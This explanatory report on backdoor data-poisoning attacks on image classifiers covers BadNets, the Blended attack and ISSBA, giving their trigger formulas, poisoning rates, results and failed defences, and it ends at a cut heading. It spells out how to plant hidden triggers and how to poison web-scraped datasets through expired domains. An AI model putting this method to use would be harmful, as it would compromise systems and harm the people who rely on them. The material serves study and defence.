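# Blended and Sample-Specific Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks

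## What a backdoor is and how poisoned training data plants it

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network's training. The network then works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the answer the attacker wants when an input carries the trigger, a change the attacker picked in advance. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor, which some papers call a Trojan. Two such attacks on image classifiers have become standard test cases. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack, which mixes one fixed picture faintly into many training images. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, the invisible sample-specific backdoor attack, which uses a neural network to write a different, hard-to-see pattern into each image. In both attacks the attacker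 changes only data, and the victim builds the backdoor into the network without knowing it by training as usual.

Chen and colleagues borrowed the word from computer security, where a backdoor is planted code that lets its author in with a secret password while the program behaves normally for everyone else. Their running example is a face-recognition system that replaces employees' badges. The attacker wants it to keep recognising staff correctly, but to mistake anyone who presents the trigger for an employee with access to most rooms. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as poisoning, meaning an attack during training. It distinguishes backdoors from availability poisoning, which degrades a model's performance on all inputs and so usually shows up in routine checks. A backdoor attacker chooses what weakness to plant, whereas an adversarial example is a slightly altered input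 that exploits a weakness an honestly trained network already has.

### The poisoned training set

An image classifier is a function $f_w$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one probability for each of $K$ classes. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. Training adjusts the network's weights, $w$, using a set of $N$ labeled images, $D_{train} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$. The attacker picks one class as the target label $y_t$, which the attacker wants the network to give every triggered image.

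Li and colleagues describe the poisoning with a function $G$ that takes a clean image and returns the same image with a trigger in it. The attacker leaves most of the training set alone (call that part $D_b$), passes the remaining images through $G$, and gives each of them the label $y_t$. These altered samples form $D_m$. The victim receives the union of the two parts:

$$D_p = D_m \cup D_b, \qquad \gamma = \frac{|D_m|}{|D_{train}|}$$

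Here $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Training then means finding the weights that solve

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} L(f_w(x), y)$$

where $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the label in the training set. This is the objective that any trainer would use on clean data. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the sum as two sums, one over clean samples and one over poisoned samples. The split exists only on paper. Nothing in the victim's software tells the two kinds of term apart, and the search is for a single set of weights that makes the total small, so those weights have to fit the attacker's relabelled images along with everything else.

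In ISSBA's notation, the altered images replace their originals, but Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker adds $n$ new samples to a training set of $N$ samples that the attacker never sees. The poisoning rate is then $n/(N+n)$. At low rates, the two ways of calculating it give nearly the same result.

### Poison, train, activate

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests many backdoor attacks on it at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. An attacker might choose "aeroplane" as the target label and a poisoning rate of 1%.

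In the first stage the attacker takes 500 images from the other nine classes, adds the trigger to each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". The other 49,500 images are unchanged, so only 1% of the training set is poisoned. But the aeroplane class grows from 5,000 images to 5,500, and about 9% of them now carry the trigger. Guo and colleagues call this share the class poisoning ratio.

In the second stage, the victim trains a network on the poisoned data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning. Training from scratch starts from random weights and adjusts every layer. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and adjusts some or all of its weights. Chen and colleagues trained one face-recognition network, DeepID, from scratch. For another, VGG-Face, they took a published model and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data, to simulate a victim with a large supply of clean images.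 Because the earlier layers had learned only from clean data, poisoning the data could change how the last layer weighs their features but could not create a new trigger detector in those layers.

In the third stage, after deployment, the attacker adds the trigger to a new photograph, say of a dog, and submits it to the model. If the attack has worked, the model classifies the photograph as "aeroplane", though it still classifies the same photograph without the trigger as "dog". NIST therefore lists control over test inputs, as well as training data, among the capabilities such an attacker needs.

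### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model gives the target label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. In the toy example, with 10,000 test images split evenly over the classes, the attacker would put the trigger into the 9,000 that do not show aeroplanes. If the model labelled 8,900 of them "aeroplane", the ASR would be 98.9%. Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of this test set because a triggered aeroplane that the model labels "aeroplane" is no evidence of a backdoor.

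A high ASR or a high clean accuracy is easy to achieve alone. On CIFAR-10, a network that labels every image "aeroplane" has an ASR of 100% if that is the attacker's target class, but a clean accuracy of only 10%. A network trained without poisoned data has high clean accuracy (Wu and colleagues measured 93.65% for one standard architecture) but should seldom respond to the trigger. The attacker needs a high ASR for the backdoor to work, and high clean accuracy because the victim will normally test the model on clean images before using it.

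Chen and colleagues used two stricter criteria. They counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, as a security system might, and they checked that a wrong trigger did not also activate the backdoor.

### BadNets, the starting point

Both attacks modify an earlier, cruder design. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a small patch onto training images, changed the labels and trained a network on the result. In their account, an attacker who could choose the architecture would use two networks, one to classify the image and one to detect the patch, with the second overriding the first. But the customer fixes the architecture, so a single network has to learn both tasks.

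Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misclassify one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Testing on a validation set would not have exposed the attack, because the set holds only clean images. They then tested US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

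In the traffic-sign test, the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, close to the clean network's 90.0%. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A victim who checked each class separately would have had a clue to the backdoor that barely showed in the average.

Gu and colleagues also tested the reverse of fine-tuning on poisoned data, in which a user downloads a backdoored network and retrains its final layers on clean data for a new task. They retrained their backdoored US sign classifier this way to recognize Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% on clean images and 70.2% on images with the trigger. The trigger reduced the backdoored network's accuracy much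 more, so part of the backdoor had survived.

*BadNets* assumes a stronger attacker than the two later papers do. Its attacker either trains the model for a paying customer or publishes it for download, and can change anything about the training. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size to make training converge. The Blended attack and ISSBA don't rely on this control over the training process. They keep the relabelling but change $G$, the way the trigger is added to the picture.

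### Visible or invisible, shared or sample-specific

Triggers differ in whether a person looking at the image would notice them, and in whether all poisoned images carry the same trigger (a shared trigger) or each carries its own (a sample-specific trigger). These two properties are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if $T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j))$ for every two different images, where $T(G(x))$ is the trigger inside the poisoned version of image $x$. The Blended attack has a shared trigger because it mixes the same picture into every image, however faintly.

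The classification that Wu and colleagues give for the attacks in their benchmark fills all four combinations:

| | Shared trigger | Sample-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | BadNets | Input-aware attack |
| Invisible | Blended | ISSBA |

The Input-aware attack is outside this report's scope and requires control of the training process, but it shows that a trigger can differ from image to image and still be visible. Compared with BadNets, Blended makes the trigger harder to see. ISSBA also varies the trigger from image to image, which Li and colleagues regard as the more important step because, they argue, the main defences of the time all relied on a shared trigger.

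The Blended attack is only loosely "invisible", because its visibility depends on how strongly the attacker mixes the trigger picture into the image. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), which calls the attack Blend and uses it to represent triggers that cover the whole image, describes it only as less obvious than a patch. The trigger does not always cover the whole image. When Li and colleagues ran the Blended attack as a comparison for ISSBA, they blended in a small square at the bottom right corner, the same pattern they used for BadNets.

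Papers also differ in their terminology. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) use "static" for shared triggers and "dynamic" for sample-specific ones. Wu and colleagues treat static versus dynamic as separate from shared versus sample-specific, and they list some attacks as both sample-specific and static.

### Who could poison the data

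A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. For the Blended attack, Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the network's architecture, weights or existing training data, and can add only a small number of samples. To match this assumption, they made the poisoned samples from images kept separate from the training images. Li and colleagues also restrict the attacker, who cannot influence the loss function, training schedule or model structure. In their experiments, however, the attacker knows somewhat more, because they trained the network that generates the triggers on the victim's clean training set.

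An insider fits these assumptions best. Chen and colleagues point to companies whose staff collect and label images, where one compromised employee could slip in a few dozen files. Their Blended attack needed 115 added images, about 0.02% of a data set of roughly 600,000, to reach a success rate above 80%. The main ISSBA experiments poisoned 10% of the training data, which means altering 10,000 images in a set of 100,000. An insider would find that much harder to do unnoticed, but the publisher of a third-party data set could do it before anyone downloads a copy.

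Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same as the training data grew, so the required percentage fell. They did not study image classifiers, but their result is a reason not to assume that a small percentage of poisoned data is harmless.

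Outsiders can poison training data that is scraped from the web. Many large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noticed that some of those addresses belong to expired domains, which anyone can buy and fill with other images. They calculated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, would have cost 60 US dollars. Older face collections were more exposed. In PubFig, for example, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. The researchers looked for signs of this attack on two of the collections and found none.

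The Blended attack and ISSBA both change the labels of poisoned images, but someone who buys domains controls only the images. The buyer can still create a mislabelled example by choosing an address that the list already labels "aeroplane" and serving a picture of a dog with the trigger added. Carlini and colleagues tested a swap of this kind with 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the collection, and changed the model's answer for a chosen picture 60% of the time. They targeted particular pictures and did not test a trigger that works on any image.

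The wrong label remains the weak point of both attacks. Anyone who checks the data can see that a dog labelled "aeroplane" is wrong, however well the attacker hides the trigger. Guo and colleagues expect such attacks to fail if the trainer inspects the data, unless there are very few poisoned images. Abad and colleagues call relabelling attacks outdated and regard clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, as the more realistic threat. NIST agrees that clean-label attacks are more realistic, but adds that they typically need more poisoned samples.

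## How the Blended attack mixes a fixed picture into training images

A wrong name under a stranger's face is harder to spot than a dog labelled "aeroplane", so someone reviewing a large collection of face photographs is more likely to notice an odd mark on a picture than a wrong name. Chen and colleagues tested the Blended attack on face recognition and wanted a trigger that such a reviewer would overlook.

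### The blending formula

The attacker picks one trigger picture, $k$, of the same size as the photographs. Each poisoned image is a weighted average of that picture and a clean photograph, $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The blend ratio, α, is the weight of the trigger picture, and the photograph has weight 1 − α. The attack blends each pixel separately and, in a colour image, blends the pixel's red, green and blue values separately too. Each value lies between 0 and 255. If a value is 120 in the photograph and 250 in the trigger picture, the blended value at α = 0.02 is 0.02 × 250 + 0.98 × 120 = 122.6, a change too small to see. At α = 0.2 it is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 120 = 146, which is visibly brighter.

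The formula is equivalent to $x' = x + \alpha(k - x)$, so each value moves a fraction α of the way from the photograph towards the trigger. No value can change by more than 255α, which is about 5 at α = 0.02 and 51 at α = 0.2. A value that is the same in both pictures does not change. The change therefore varies from photograph to photograph, although every poisoned image contains the same $\alpha k$.

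Chen and colleagues used two trigger pictures: a drawing of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty, and random noise with values between 0 and 255. They generated the noise once and used the same picture in every poisoned image. At the same blend ratio, the cartoon is much easier to see. With α = 0.2, Hello Kitty shows up like a watermark across the face, while the noise is still hard to notice, probably because it has no outlines and looks like camera grain. The researchers judged this themselves from sample images and report no test with other viewers.

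### A faint trigger in training and a stronger one in use

The attacker can choose different values of α for the poisoned training images ($\alpha_{train}$) and the images submitted to the finished system ($\alpha_{test}$). A low $\alpha_{train}$ makes it less likely that someone checking the training data will find and delete the poisoned images. That reviewer never sees the images submitted later, so $\alpha_{test}$ can be higher. Chen and colleagues found that raising $\alpha_{test}$ always made the attack work better. When they gave the backdoored networks the trigger picture alone ($\alpha_{test} = 1$), the networks always output the target label.

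Much of the later research dropped this distinction. Wu and colleagues note that most researchers studying poisoning attacks assume the same trigger in training and testing. Scores from such tests are not directly comparable with those in the 2017 paper.

### The face-recognition experiment

The photographs came from YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of cropped and aligned video frames, each labelled with the name of the person it shows. After removing everyone with fewer than 100 images, Chen and colleagues had 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They divided the images into three non-overlapping sets for training, making poisoned images and testing, with 10 test images per person.

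That separation may have been weaker than it looks. The original video collection, Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces*, averages only 2.15 clips per person and about 181 frames per clip, so many images of the same person are nearly identical. Chen and colleagues do not mention keeping all the frames of a clip in the same set. If they did not do this, the attacker had near-copies of the training images, and the test images were easier to classify than new photographs would have been.

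Chen and colleagues mainly attacked DeepID, a nine-layer network that takes images of 47 by 55 pixels. They trained it for 450 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version that scored best on the test set. Without poisoning, it reached 97.83% accuracy on clean images.

They took $n$ faces from the poisoning set, blended the trigger into each, labeled them all as one randomly chosen person, and added them to the training data. After training, they blended the trigger into every clean face in the data set and counted how many the network identified as the target person. Because of their 0.85 threshold, the success rates are, if anything, lower than under the usual rule of accepting the most probable label.

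### What the attack achieved

The table gives the attack success rate for six of the combinations that Chen and colleagues tried against DeepID.

| Trigger picture | α in training | α in use | 115 poisoned images | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 48.03% | 92.96% | 94.01% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 91.79% | 99.89% | 99.92% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.2 | 75.44% | 95.70% | 99.61% | 99.99% |
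| Random noise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 68.88% | 96.74% | 99.87% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 74.70% | 75.02% | 93.15% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 100% |

In the second row, α is 0.02, so no colour value in a training image changes by more than about 5 out of 255. Yet 115 such images were enough for a success rate of 83%, and 577 for almost 100%. The highest success rate with 115 images was 97.43%, for random noise.

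Both results depend on a much stronger trigger at test time than in training. The 83% result was obtained with $\alpha_{test} = 0.2$, at which Hello Kitty is plainly visible, and the 97.43% result with $\alpha_{test} = 0.5$, at which the submitted image is half face and half noise. With noise at 0.2 in both training and testing, 115 images gave only 53.74%. With noise at 0.1 in both, even 1,154 images gave only 44.90%. Chen and colleagues did not test Hello Kitty at equal ratios. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that an attacker can hide the trigger from someone who reviews the training data, but it gives much less support to the claim that the trigger can stay invisible at both stages.

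Training with a stronger trigger sometimes made the attack less successful. Networks trained with noise at 0.2 responded less to faint noise, at 0.1, than networks trained with noise at 0.1, for all four numbers of poisoned images. With 1,154 poisoned images, the success rate was 14.17% after training at 0.2 and 44.90% after training at 0.1. In the first column of the table, training with Hello Kitty at 0.02 also beat training at 0.05, but the order reversed with 230 images, so this result may be chance. Later studies found the same pattern in other data. For example, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) showed that attack success peaks at a moderate training strength and then declines.

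Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in every setting with up to 577 poisoned images. It fell most, to 95.59%, with 1,154 poisoned images and the faintest trigger, Hello Kitty at 0.02. At that setting, the network misclassified about 290 more of the 12,830 test images. Only ten test images show the target person, so nearly all the new errors were on other people's faces. With the same number of poisoned images at 0.05, accuracy was 97.22%. A poisoned face with a very faint trigger is almost identical to a clean one, so learning to react to the trigger probably also makes the network less reliable on some clean faces. An attacker who makes the training trigger fainter to get past a reviewer may therefore make the finished model look slightly worse in testing.

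### How small an attack of 115 images is

The 115 poisoned images are 0.02% of the whole data set, but DeepID was not trained on the whole set in each epoch. Some people had far more images than others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person for each epoch, 115,470 in all. The numbers of poisoned images appear to be round percentages of that total: 115 is 0.1%, 577 is 0.5% and 1,154 is 1%.

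Poisoned images make up a much larger share of the target person's images than of the whole data set. The average person in the data set has about 470 images, so for a target with that many, adding 115 poisoned ones would make them about a fifth of the total. Anyone who looked through the target's images would find that roughly every fifth one showed somebody else. If the draw treated clean and poisoned images alike, about 18 of the target's 90 images in every epoch carried the trigger, and the network processed such an image about 8,000 times over 450 epochs. With 1,154 poisoned images, about 64 of the 90 would carry the trigger.

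The attacker needs this many images because the trigger has to work on any face. Chen and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, in which the trigger is one particular photograph and the system only has to misidentify that photograph and slightly noisy copies of it. They made five poisoned copies by randomly changing each colour value by up to 5 levels. In ten runs, each with a different photograph, five copies were enough for a 100% success rate.

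### Glasses as a trigger

The Blended attack works only if the attacker can edit the image before the network receives it, because a person in front of a camera can't overlay a faint cartoon on their whole face. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the attack's practical use, so they designed two variants in which the trigger is something a person can wear.

In the accessory variant, the attacker pastes a picture of glasses over the eyes at full strength and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. The blended-accessory variant applies the blending formula, but only where the glasses are:

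$$x'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha k_{ij} + (1-\alpha)x_{ij} & \text{if pixel } (i,j) \text{ is on the glasses} \\ x_{ij} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

This formula covers all three attacks. It describes the Blended attack when the fixed picture fills the whole image, and the accessory variant when α = 1. The blended-accessory variant takes the idea of two separate ratios furthest. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.2 in training, where the glasses are hard to make out, and to 1 in use, where the attacker wears the glasses to trigger the backdoor.

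With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%. Black-framed reading glasses were much less effective. The success rate was 7.25% for the large size with 57 images and 22.13% for the medium size with 115. The attack needed about ten times as many images with the reading glasses to reach the same level as with the sunglasses, although with 577 images every pair passed 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

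A later study indicates that the attack works with many accessories besides sunglasses. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) attacked the same network on the same face collection with 50 accessories, including hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches. They used 500 poisoned images for each accessory and blended it in at ratios of 0.2 to 0.4. The average success rate was 99.19% and the lowest was 87.24%, with no loss of clean accuracy on average. The study does not show how often 57 poisoned images would be enough, because it used 500, close to the 577 at which all of Chen and colleagues' glasses had worked.

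### Real glasses on real people

Pasting glasses onto a photograph is still digital editing. For a physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles in each of two real pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. This gave 50 unedited photographs.

For each pair of glasses, Chen and colleagues held back one person's five photographs for testing, so the network never saw that person's face during training. They poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four people, plus up to 180 faces from the data set with the glasses blended in digitally. They found that the attack needed both kinds of poisoned image to succeed.

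Success rates differed from person to person, and each is based on five photographs, so one photograph shifts a rate by 20 points. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% after 40 poisoned images, but the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses were less effective. After 80 poisoned images, every person's success rate was at least 20%, meaning at least one photograph worked. Chen and colleagues consider this a serious threat because one good angle is enough to be let in. Some photographs that showed the glasses almost from the side also worked.

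Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, called these results mixed and ran a larger test, with seven objects, ten volunteers and 3,205 photographs. On one standard network, with a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects had attack success rates of at least 98%. The rate for clip-on earrings was only 69%, because the networks relied little on the edge of the face. The training set held roughly 430 clean photographs before the researchers added shifted and rotated copies, so a quarter means about 140 poisoned ones. That number is within the range that Chen and colleagues used in 2017, although 25% sounds far higher than any poisoning rate in their paper.

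### The wrong-key test

Chen and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would also respond to the wrong trigger picture, because innocent people would set off and expose a backdoor that responded to any pair of glasses. They measured how often the network gave the target label when images of people other than the target contained a different trigger picture, or "wrong key". They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this test, so low-confidence answers also counted. The rate was 0% for the Blended attack and all the other variants, including the physical ones, so the networks had evidently learned something more specific than the presence of an object or pattern over a face.

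The test covers only the wrong keys that the researchers tried, and later work found others that do open such backdoors. Raj and colleagues collected 50 accessories that were similar but not identical to the attackers' set, and used the network's responses to decide which to try and where to place them. For 92% of the backdoored networks, they found an accessory that sent more than 80% of faces to the target label. Sometimes it differed in type or colour from the real trigger. However, about half of the networks they searched that had no planted backdoor also had an accessory that pushed most faces into one class, so poisoning is not the only cause.

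Someone who has a copy of the network can compute substitute triggers, which works better than trying on glasses. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) built working substitutes for patch triggers without seeing the originals, though they say that their method does not carry over directly to blended triggers. For Blended, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) computed a separate pattern for each image in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, changes of at most 8 levels per colour value produced the target label 97% of the time. Some of these patterns may be adversarial examples, so this number alone does not prove that they used the planted backdoor. The researchers therefore ran a second search, which steered each image towards the network's internal response to the real trigger.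 It succeeded on 99.5% of images, with changes of up to 32 levels, while the real trigger succeeded on 84%. A score of 0% on a few hand-picked keys is thus good evidence against accidental activation, but it does not show that only the attacker can use the backdoor.

### Three simple defences that failed

Chen and colleagues tried three defences. The first counted the images per person, since an attack adds images to one label. It failed because the counts were already very uneven. Clips in the video collection range from 48 to 6,070 frames, so another 115 images under one name do not stand out.

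The second was an outlier filter, which deletes the 5% of training images that lie furthest from the average of them all. It removed none of the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues ran it only on the single-photograph attack and the blended-accessory variant, but it would probably have missed most Blended images too. At α = 0.2, a blended image keeps 80% of the photograph's difference from the average and gains 20% of the trigger picture's. If the two differences are unrelated, blending moves the image closer to the average unless the trigger picture is more than three times as far from the average as the photograph.

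The third defence was to retrain only the last layer of VGG-Face, a 38-layer network already trained on 2.6 million clean photographs of celebrities. Compared with DeepID, the attack needed more poisoned images when the trigger was Hello Kitty and fewer when it was random noise. With Hello Kitty, at a blend ratio of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, the attacker needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach a 92.70% success rate, whereas 230 had given 95.70% on DeepID. With random noise, at ratios of 0.2 and 0.5, 11 images gave 99.86%, about a tenth of the number used for a similar result on DeepID.

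Chen and colleagues did not investigate the reason. One plausible explanation is that the poisoned data could not change the earlier layers. An image that is half noise probably produces a response in those layers that no ordinary face does, and the last layer can easily learn to associate that response with the target. A faint cartoon probably leaves the response to the face largely unchanged. The glasses fell between the noise and the cartoon, with pasted sunglasses needing 230 images to pass 90% and blended ones needing 1,154. In the physical test, VGG-Face was no more resistant than DeepID. For one person in reading glasses it was less resistant, as 20 poisoned images gave 100%, while 200 had not been enough on DeepID.

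Chen and colleagues tested the Blended attack with only two pictures, and the results differed too much to predict how many images a third picture would need. It is just as hard to extrapolate to other kinds of image, because they tested only aligned faces, which all have their eyes and mouth in about the same place. A fixed overlay may be easier to learn there than on photographs of dogs and aeroplanes, where the background changes from one image to the next. They expected the attack to work on other machine-learning models, but both networks they tested are old designs, and DeepID is tiny by today's standards. The figure of 115 images comes from one network, one collection of faces and a trigger that the attacker makes much stronger when using the backdoor.

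## How ISSBA writes a different hidden pattern into each image

The Blended attack mixes the same picture into every image it poisons. For ISSBA, Li and colleagues instead used a neural network that computes a different pattern for each image, based on what the image shows. The network's design comes from research on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside other data.

### StegaStamp, a network that hides messages in photographs

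In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) set out to hide web links in printed photographs. Someone would scan the photograph with a phone to read the link, as with a QR code but without the black and white squares.

The system has two main networks. The encoder receives a photograph and a 100-bit message and returns a photograph that looks nearly the same. The decoder receives only the returned photograph and estimates the message. Tancik and colleagues trained the two networks together on photographs paired with random messages. They did not specify where or how to hide the bits, so training determined both.

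One layer of the encoder turns the 100 bits into a grid of 50 by 50 cells with three values each, and the encoder then enlarges this grid to 400 by 400, the size of the photograph. It stacks the grid with the photograph, so that every pixel has three colour values and three message values. (The paper's architecture table lists these six values, but its text mentions only four.) A U-Net then processes the stacked values. This type of network shrinks an image in stages to take in larger areas, then enlarges it again, copying fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. It outputs the residual, which is the amount to add to each colour value. Adding the residual to the photograph gives the encoded image.

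ISSBA depends on the same message producing a different residual in each photograph. This happens because the U-Net computes the residual from both the photograph and the message.

A link hidden in a printed image has to survive printing and photographing, so Tancik and colleagues distorted the encoded images during training before the decoder received them. They tilted, blurred and recoloured the images, added noise and applied JPEG compression. They then tested the system with three printers, three screens and three cameras, and the decoder recovered 98.7% of the bits on average. Because some bits still come out wrong, the system uses part of the message for error correction, which leaves 56 usable bits. A version trained without distortions failed as soon as the researchers warped, blurred or compressed the image. Messages of 150 or 200 bits left marks that were much easier to see than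 those left by 100-bit messages.

### Four losses that pull against each other

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = \lambda_M L_M + \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_P L_P$$

Li and colleagues kept all four for ISSBA and used the weights in the last column.

| Loss | What it measures | What it pushes the encoder to do | Weight in ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_R$, residual | The squared size of the changes to the colour values | Make small changes, and prefer many tiny ones to a few large ones | 2.0 |
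| $L_P$, perceptual (LPIPS) | How far apart the two images are in the features of a trained image-recognition network | Avoid changes that would alter how the image looks to a person | 1.5 |
| $L_C$, critic | How well a third network, the critic, can tell encoded images from originals | Avoid recognisable traces of the encoding | 0.5 |
| $L_M$, message | The decoder's errors on the bits, as cross-entropy | Write a pattern strong and distinct enough to read | 1.5 |

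The first three losses are lowest when the encoder leaves the image unchanged. The message loss falls as the pattern becomes easier to read, and on its own it would allow the encoder to print a visible code across the photograph. The weights set the balance between the message loss and the other three.

Tancik and colleagues found that training went better if the three image losses started with a weight of zero. The encoder first learned to convey the message however much it changed the picture, then learned to make the changes less visible as the weights rose. They also found that the encoder added distracting patterns around the edges of the picture, perhaps to help the decoder locate the picture, so they had to raise the residual penalty there. An encoder can evidently leave marks besides the bits it was meant to hide, which could affect what a classifier learns from ISSBA's images.

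Li and colleagues trained their encoder and decoder for 140,000 steps on batches of 16 images. Training took 7 hours 35 minutes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 3 hours 40 minutes on faces. They do not say whether they kept the simulated printing and camera distortions.

### From one photograph to a working backdoor

Suppose the target label is "aeroplane" and the attacker picks a photograph of a dog to poison. The attacker also picks a string to stand for the target label. Li and colleagues allow the name of the class, its number or even a random character. The trained encoder receives the photograph $x$ and the string $s$, computes a residual $R_\theta(x, s)$ and adds it:

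$$G(x) = x + R_\theta(x, s)$$

The encoded image still looks like the original photograph of the dog. The attacker labels it "aeroplane", puts it back into the training set and repeats the process with other photographs and the same string. Encoding takes 0.2 seconds per image, so 10,000 images take about 33 minutes.

The attacker can now delete the decoder, whose only purpose was to make the encoder write something that a network could detect. The victim receives only image files and labels. In the published code of Li and colleagues, one program uses a ready-trained encoder to write the poisoned images, and a separate script trains the classifier.

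The victim then trains an ordinary classifier, which has no component for reading messages. However, the images of dogs, cars and horses labelled "aeroplane" have only the encoder's pattern in common. Predicting the target label whenever that pattern is present lowers the training loss, so the classifier learns to do it.

To use the backdoor, the attacker runs a new photograph through the same encoder with the same string and submits the output. The attacker therefore has to keep the encoder, whereas anyone with a copy of the trigger picture can use a Blended backdoor. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, describe this as changing the secret key from the trigger itself to the trigger generator and the string.

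Li and colleagues say the classifier learns a mapping from the string to the target label, but their experiments do not show that it distinguishes this string from any other. Every poisoned image carries the same string, and no correctly labelled image carries a different one, so a classifier that reacted to any trace of the encoder would fit the training data just as well. Encoding test images with a wrong string would show whether the classifier tells strings apart. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the Blended attack, using wrong trigger pictures, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The benchmark BackdoorBench offers ready-made ISSBA images with only one bit embedded in them, so a classifier trained on those images has very little string to learn.

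### Results without a defence

Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on two datasets. The first was a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The second had 38,000 images of the 100 people with the most photographs in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces, and four fifths of those images were used for training. They used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, and poisoned 10% of the training images.

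| Training data | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet ASR | MS-Celeb-1M clean accuracy | MS-Celeb-1M ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 85.8% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blended (small square) | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

ISSBA did about as well as BadNets, whose trigger is a plain white square, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned network's. Li and colleagues write that ISSBA reduced accuracy less than either of the other attacks, which is true on faces. On ImageNet, BadNets did not reduce accuracy, and with 10,000 test images, gaps of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The comparison with Blended is also narrow, because they blended in only a small corner square, at a ratio of 0.1, rather than a picture covering the whole image.

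The attack also worked with another network and other target labels. With VGG-16, an older and larger network, the ASR was 98.6% on ImageNet and 100% on faces. With three other target labels, it was between 99.3% and 100%. The ASR stayed above 95% on both datasets when the poisoning rate was lowered to 2%.

Even a 2% poisoning rate adds many images to the target class. Each ImageNet class has 500 training images. At a 10% rate, the attacker adds about 10,000 mislabelled images to one class, or 20 for every real image. At 2%, the ratio is still 4 to 1. For the faces, the ratios are about 10 to 1 and 2 to 1. By contrast, in the Blended attack with 115 images, poisoned faces made up roughly a fifth of an average target's pictures. A reviewer who opened the target folder of an ISSBA data set would see mostly mislabelled pictures, however well the encoder had hidden the pattern.

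Average accuracy would not be very informative about this class either. Only 50 of the 10,000 ImageNet test images belong to it, so even if the classifier got all of them wrong, clean accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

### With fewer poisoned images, the attack can fail

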